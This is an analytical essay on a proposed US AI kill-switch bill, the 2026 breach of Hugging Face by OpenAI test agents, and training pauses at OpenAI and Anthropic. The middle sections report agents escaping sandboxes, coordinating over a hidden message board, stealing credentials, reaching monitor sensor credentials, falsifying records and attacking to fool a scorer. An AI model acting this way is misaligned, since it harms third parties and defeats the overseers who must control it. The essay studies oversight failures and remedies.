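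Nothing in the bill would have prevented the Commerce Department from using export law anyway. But the two procedures differ in ways that would matter next time:

| | The Fable 5 order | An order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department, with no review by other departments | The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Ground | Risk that foreign military intelligence could use the model | A covered incident that has already occurred |
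| Explanation | A private letter without details | A report to Congress on the incident and the reasons |
| Challenge | A customer's lawsuit | A request for reconsideration within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Restart | Negotiated | No rule |

The bill would let a company object to an order, but the company would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would have no expiry date, and the company would not be told in advance what evidence would get it lifted.

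The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. It began in an internal test, so OpenAI could have claimed the exclusion for structured testing. The department could have replied that it stopped being a test when the agents broke into another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports that reply, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

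The bill also applies to technology that a company offers to others. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing. The bill probably would not cover the unreleased model, and whether it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol is debatable. Anadolu Agency likewise concludes that the incident would not necessarily have triggered the law.

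The sponsors could close this gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects computers outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally. Companies could still run dangerous tests in isolation without reporting each one. Even with these changes, an order from Washington would have come too late for Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion itself. Perez's proposals would add an emergency power over the infrastructure an agent runs on and a duty to maintain a way to stop the agent at every point where someone could halt it.

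### Support and opposition

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to stop a system that goes wrong. Moran wants development to continue and describes control over technology as stewardship. Their office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Support for the general idea is strong, but voters could still disagree about what should count as an incident. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI also supports the bill, but thinks the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI will need further work.

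Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts the government could use the power quickly enough against a cyberattack, and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

Thierer is probably right about speed, given the consultation the bill requires. His worry about misuse also has some basis in the text because "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a coding agent that cleans up the wrong folder. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, but this would do less to restrain an unreasonable secretary than a reasonable one. His point about a legal minimum is weaker because that minimum is a working switch, and a company that already has one gives up nothing by keeping it. The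 sponsors were already working on the bill before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, although Reason's article treats the bill as a hasty reaction to the breach. A draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach may still have hurried the bill's introduction.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the practical question of how companies would keep working after an ordered shutdown, which Fable 5's users had just experienced. Under the bill, the department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Companies would have to notify affected users where practicable, but not before a shutdown. A hospital or power company that relies on a covered model would need its own fallback whether or not the bill passes.

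### The bill and its rivals in Congress

On 26 November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November and will control the House from January, so he will be better placed to get a vote then.

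The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties in those areas, a ban Lieu opposes. Trahan has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published its text by late November. Moran's separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to send reports to the Commerce Department.

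Audits and incident reports could supply the shared evidence that officials and Anthropic lacked in June. Without it, a shutdown power would invite the same dispute. Lieu is drafting a further bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. If Congress passed both that bill and H.R. 9917, the secretary who ordered a shutdown would at least have test results that the company had not selected.

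## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The 15-day reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act would start only once a company learns of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. By then, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and announced it without knowing who was behind it.

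### What the test environment was supposed to prevent

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off safeguards that block such work in its public products, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Instead, it isolated each agent in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the other agents.

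Both barriers depended on the same internal service, which the agents used for their work. When agents got around the controls on that service, they could reach the internet and one another. OpenAI had designed its oversight on the assumption that agents were separate and could do little outside their sandboxes, which was no longer true.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

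OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small minority. But in a large test, only one agent has to find a gap. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. The formula for random audits gives a 1 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent agents finds it, and an 86 percent chance with 20,000. A trial of 100 agents would probably have made the environment look safe. Once agents can communicate, the one that finds the gap can tell the others.

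### Warnings before the attack

The first warning came about six weeks before the attack. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the agents using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

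A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July responders discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC and had a new message board later that day.

OpenAI had stopped the activity and repaired the service but had not corrected the model. The main research model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. The rebuild happened to erase the old messages, and the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

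Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June the problem was clearly a failure to act, since staff had noticed the activity, knew which test it came from and decided to let it run. They had no agreed trigger for stopping the test. Their decision may have looked reasonable at the time, because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to behave like attackers, so suspicious activity is a weak sign of trouble. A rule that the test always stops when isolated agents make contact with each other would have left less to staff's judgement.

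People on call at OpenAI received the alert and investigated it two weeks before the attack, so job loss played no part in this failure.

### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

The agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. By early Sunday they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, puts their last action at 2:14 p.m. on Monday, about 58 hours after the first extraction. The security team had by then cut off network access.

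Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based system for sorting security alerts with flagging the attack. In its later timeline, the company acknowledges that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but that it did not give them a high enough priority or connect them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

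The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face cut it off. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of the main coordinators, and that the agents had learned little that helped them. OpenAI didn't end those runs in response to the attack, which it didn't know about. The cut-off still mattered, because the remaining agents copied private source code early on Monday.

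Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents did read five datasets of test solutions, and nobody can undo the copying of private data. The company stopped the agents before they did anything worse, but people had only minutes or hours to prevent that kind of harm.

Hugging Face needed AI to work out what had happened, because the attack involved more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own servers, and did in hours what would usually take days. It does not consider this an argument against safeguards, but it advises companies to have a suitable model ready before an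 attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), but it didn't know which AI model the attacker had used.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

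By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 p.m. UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m. During those roughly five and a half hours, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Such credentials might let an attacker interfere with the monitoring, so a few more hours' delay could have made the next alert less likely.

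The alert did not indicate that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account with the outside service. The two companies could now connect their investigations, and OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

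OpenAI was partly lucky to discover the attack on Hugging Face when it did. It says the activity that set off the alert was not part of the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face followed up the server name in its records.

Some activity also continued after the test was stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and shut down the places where the models exchanged messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

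### Who could stop the agents

Each party could stop only part of the attack, or didn't know that it needed to:

| Who | What they could stop | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Access to its own servers and accounts | Who was running the agents, and what they were trying to achieve |
| OpenAI | The tests, the models and the agents' access to its network | Until 20 July, that its agents had entered Hugging Face |
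| Other services whose accounts the agents used | Activity through those accounts | The rest of the attack |

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing the source of the attack because it controlled the servers under attack. But cutting the agents off did not stop them from running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have halted every run at the start, but it lacked the knowledge it needed to use that power. Gaube and colleagues count such knowledge as a basic requirement of oversight.

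The gap matters most when the victim is less capable than Hugging Face. A small company with no security team might not have detected the intrusion or found the clues that linked it to OpenAI. An operator that relies on victims to report its agents' misconduct will therefore tend to miss the cases where victims most need its help.

### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI's first statement gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing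 the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers.

The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The attack could not have improved their results.

The second explanation has better support, since the investigators could read the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face had only traces of their actions. OpenAI accepted it only in part in its August account. The company still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but said that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. If the investigators are right, guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the motive, but giving agents a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible might have weakened it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made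 up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

During the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but expected it to help the group. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent can mean no harm and still knowingly exceed its task and steal credentials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer, not at people who might shut them down.

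### How far the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. Nearly all their evidence dates from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the warnings in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

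The investigators found their first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to select the worst behaviour. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board that week. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, although more skilful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

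The more serious weakness is that the investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. They also had no access to the main model, so they could not test how it would behave in other circumstances.

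The numbers of agents and the order of events are fairly certain, because messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's records overlap. The agents' motives are less certain, and the investigation provides almost no evidence on how often such agents would do this elsewhere. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of this kind, with the ability to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would address the gaps in evidence about both motives and frequency.

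### Detection times in three cases

Two other cases from 2026 took longer to become known. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

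| Case | Access began | Noticed | Reported | Time to notice | Time from noticing to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as victim | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July, publicly | At most 58 hours | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI as operator | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July publicly | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare files, OpenAI as operator | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September, to the government | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
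| Anthropic's tests, earliest breach | April, day unknown | Unknown | 30 July, publicly | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's earliest breach happened between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure, but that includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the breach and the time it took to investigate and report it. Noticing within an hour and waiting three months to report would be a very different problem from taking three months to notice and reporting the next day.

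OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack faster than the Medicare access, but the attack was much larger and a victim had already announced it. The Medicare access may therefore be the better guide to how long an operator takes to find a breach without outside help. Three cases are too few for an average, and they probably make detection look better than it is, because the table can't include breaches that nobody has noticed.

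### Misconfigured tests as an explanation

Badly configured tests may explain these events. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials and ran them without its usual protections, and noze argues that ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face made the intrusion far worse. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In an experiment after the attack, it found that instructions and software like those in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. If configuration was the problem, people could fix the tests without drawing wider conclusions about their ability to control AI agents.

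This argument has considerable merit, particularly for Anthropic's breaches, but it explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. OpenAI had found and repaired a serious weakness on 5 and 6 July, and agents got out again within two days through flaws nobody had known about. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of attacking agents would leave about seven of the 700, and one could be enough to open the way for others.

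Oversight also has to work when systems are misconfigured, because people will keep making mistakes. Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody there had prepared for the consequences. OpenAI's technical report likewise says that human error and unrelated changes create gaps in the company's own systems, and that no company should assume any single control is fully reliable. A configuration mistake may explain how an agent got out, but not why OpenAI took nine days to learn of the attack.

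Other evidence suggests the attack was not a one-off. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The incidents vary widely in seriousness, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many agents were running. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

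Besides the training pauses, OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the system, so this is a weaker test than catching something new. Another alert also might not have been enough, given what staff did with the one on 27 June.

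The change to the decision rule may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams it pages for the most severe alerts can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it now expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure. If staff had met both limits on 19 July, they would have paused the test by 1:03 p.m., an hour and 40 minutes before the agents reached the stored secrets.

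## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff halt one activity at a time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended whole categories of training and testing. Both companies did this voluntarily, and some of the pauses ended before the public heard of them.

### What stops when training stops

In a training run, computers adjust a model's weights in many small steps, often over weeks on thousands of chips. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers can pause the run by stopping the computing jobs, then resume it later from the last checkpoint. The stored weights do nothing in the meantime, so a paused run is normally in a safe state.

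Reinforcement learning (RL) complicates this a little because a model in training can also act as an AI agent. It makes attempts that are then scored, and it now makes many of them with code, browsers and other tools. Stopping the run doesn't undo any changes it has made to other computers.

The main obstacle to pausing is the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. As an illustration with invented numbers, 100,000 idle chips at \$2 an hour each would cost \$4.8 million a day, or about \$67 million over two weeks. A company can use the chips for other work, so it probably worries more about a competitor releasing a model first.

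The safeguards may eventually take up more computing time than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring would take a sixth of the computing power otherwise available for that activity, equivalent to losing two weeks of computing in every twelve.

### Two weeks in August, and a longer wait for the largest run

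The companies disclosed five main pauses between August and October:

| What the company paused | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and the cyber abilities of Astra, an upcoming model | Two weeks | None published beforehand |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | Tests of safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" |
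| OpenAI: all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's internet access on 20 September | 6 to 11 days | A confirmed repair and further security tests |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations of unreleased models | The breaches disclosed on 30 July | Ended by 31 August | New practices for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL | The same | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | A new classifier, and manual review for some tasks |

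Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week RL pause had already ended when OpenAI announced it on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). tbreak pointed out that customers could also keep using released models.

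OpenAI had a published rule for only one of its two triggers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra safeguards for models with "Critical" abilities, both during development and before release. In cybersecurity, "Critical" roughly means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might be such a model and slowed its development, as the framework required. The framework gave OpenAI's staff a reason to slow down that they had already agreed on, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

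The largest RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment, though it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. This describes a less demanding condition than finding evidence of alignment, because a company can put requirements in place by a chosen date, whereas a test of a model's behaviour may go badly.

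OpenAI did publish some evidence about behaviour. It gave models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but OpenAI reported the result without saying how many tests it ran. If a model behaves well in 100 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a run with tens of thousands of agents, hundreds could behave badly at that rate. The run that OpenAI restarted was also meant to train future versions of Astra, and a test of the existing version can't show how those will behave.

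### The September pause and its restart

Twenty-three days after the restart, an agent in another training run gained limited internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

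If the alert belonged to the most severe class, the August rule gave OpenAI's staff 30 minutes, and they took five times that long. The failure of the automatic stop was also a poor reason to hesitate, because it meant a person had to act. Even so, they responded within hours to an agent that had escaped, whereas in July they took nine days to discover the attack.

OpenAI abandoned the model even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did. Penalties are the usual way to correct a model in RL, but OpenAI evidently did not consider this one sufficient. It then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. These conditions were more specific than those for the August run, and OpenAI published them while the pause was still in force.

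In a looser statement to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (published in the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The company added that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. The Associated Press dates the wider decision to pause to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about six days.

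OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws and misconfigured services, and the company made repairs before restarting. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The tests are more convincing because they found real faults, though even agents good at finding flaws may have missed some.

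OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone relying on its September statement could have believed for three weeks that training was still on hold.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and gives them a stored copy of parts of the web to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders will again have trouble judging whether it has met its condition.

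### Anthropic's pauses, a rollback and a freeze

Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It had suspended cyber evaluations of unreleased models at outside organisations and, briefly, those it ran itself. It restarted its internal evaluations after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to check before every evaluation that the test environment was sealed, and to confirm that the tasks could be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

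The company also paused RL in its higher-risk environments. An environment is a set of tasks a model practises on, together with the software that scores it. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the pause as smaller than OpenAI's and notes how little Anthropic disclosed about it. It also argues that alerting a person matters more than the automatic block, because even a failed escape attempt is a sign that something is wrong with the model. This seems right, as long as the person investigates.

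On 19 August, Anthropic said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But if Anthropic's own RL pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, it had probably begun before that statement. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models had shown.

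Two earlier interventions at Anthropic received less attention. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and continued from there. Anthropic lost three days of training.

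A rollback like this corrects the model as well as stopping it, but it discards roughly all the training done since the fault first appeared. If staff notice the fault after three days, they lose about three days of training, but after two months the loss may be too large to justify a rollback. Quick detection therefore helps even when nothing irreversible is happening. A rollback changes only the model, so it could not have undone the copying of Hugging Face's data.

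In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because its teams were building them faster than anyone could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and the flags were piling up. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output had the same problem. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of the environments it was using. Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

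That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. The company had enough engineers, but too few had been doing this work. It admits that the effort largely overlooked evaluations at outside organisations, where the breaches it disclosed in July took place.

### Who could check

The companies decided when to pause, how much to pause and when to restart. The government had no part in OpenAI's decision to delay Astra. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

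Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, criticised OpenAI's August announcement as "safety by press release" in remarks that tbreak quoted. She questioned whether companies' promises are enough without government supervision. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement but said that the details and the follow-through would matter. Both reactions are reasonable, because OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, including embarrassing failures, but readers had no way to check its announcement.

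On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on an external pilot review they had carried out of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this. Anthropic is planning an independent review of its own incidents with METR.

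A partial pause is especially hard to verify. If a company shut down a whole data centre, its electricity use would fall and outsiders might notice. In August OpenAI stopped one kind of training while other work continued, so its chips may have been almost as busy as before. To confirm a pause like that, someone would need to see which jobs were running on the chips and know what each was for.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

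Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped this promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, six months before its RL pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such a condition is that a company which pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one, leaving the world no safer. This is a serious argument, but when two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so the policy would require neither to pause. It would apply only when one company was well ahead, even though the pressure to take risks is probably greatest when the race is close.

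Anthropic paused in the summer even though it no longer had the pledge. A pledge would not have guaranteed a pause, because the company would still have judged its own safeguards. But a public promise lets employees and outsiders hold the company to a definite commitment, when they could otherwise only argue that a pause would be wise.

### The letter and the embedded evaluators

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Perez, they called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

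The letter gave outsiders no new powers, but the employees who wrote it have some leverage because their companies still need them to build the models. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, they would lose that leverage if AI took over most of their research. They therefore have a reason to get binding rules while the companies still depend on them.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to embedding evaluators too. They could see whether a run had stopped and whether the company had met its conditions for restarting. This would have helped in October, when the public didn't know that training had resumed. However, nobody has given the evaluators the authority to stop a run, and their usefulness would depend largely on whether they could publish their findings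 without the company's permission.

A safety case would give such evaluators something specific to check. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong in September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false on 20 September. The second was closer to true, since someone did receive an alert.

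If a company wrote down such assumptions before training and agreed to stop whenever one failed, staff would have less reason to argue about whether a run should continue. If it also showed the safety case to outsiders in advance, they could point out a weak assumption before an agent violated it. But a safety case covers only the assumptions its writers thought to state. In July OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so a list of known risks would not have included them.

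Coordinated checkpoints address each company's fear of losing ground if it stops alone. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where it puts safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which it wants to be "lawful, verifiable, effective". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so such an agreement may need a government's approval.

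### China and the refusal to brake

In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to end its lead over China. On 8 October Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, similarly argued that China would not stop and that a global pause would be difficult to enforce. Ted Lieu agreed that slowing AI down was not an option. According to MeriTalk, Guthrie and Lieu both want developers to keep a kill switch instead.

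The difficulty of enforcement is a strong objection to a long worldwide moratorium, because every country would have to trust that the others weren't training models in secret. It is a much weaker objection to the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's two publicly reported pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total, counting the second as 11. If the time horizon of OpenAI's models doubles every four months and all progress had stopped for those 25 days, their horizon would have ended up about 13 percent shorter than otherwise. This overstates the loss, because smaller training runs continued in August. Frequent pauses would add up, however, and OpenAI expects more of them.

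Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, it could spend a few weeks repairing a faulty safeguard and still be ahead, and by Anthropic's own standard a company with a significant lead should be willing to pause. Trump and Xi Jinping had just agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. That is much less than a joint pause, but it suggests that the two governments can cooperate on some of these dangers.

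A kill switch is a sensible requirement, but it does not replace a rule for training. Lieu's bill probably would not cover unreleased models, and the model that reached the internet on 20 September was still in training. OpenAI's staff could already stop that run, but they took two and a half hours to decide to do so.
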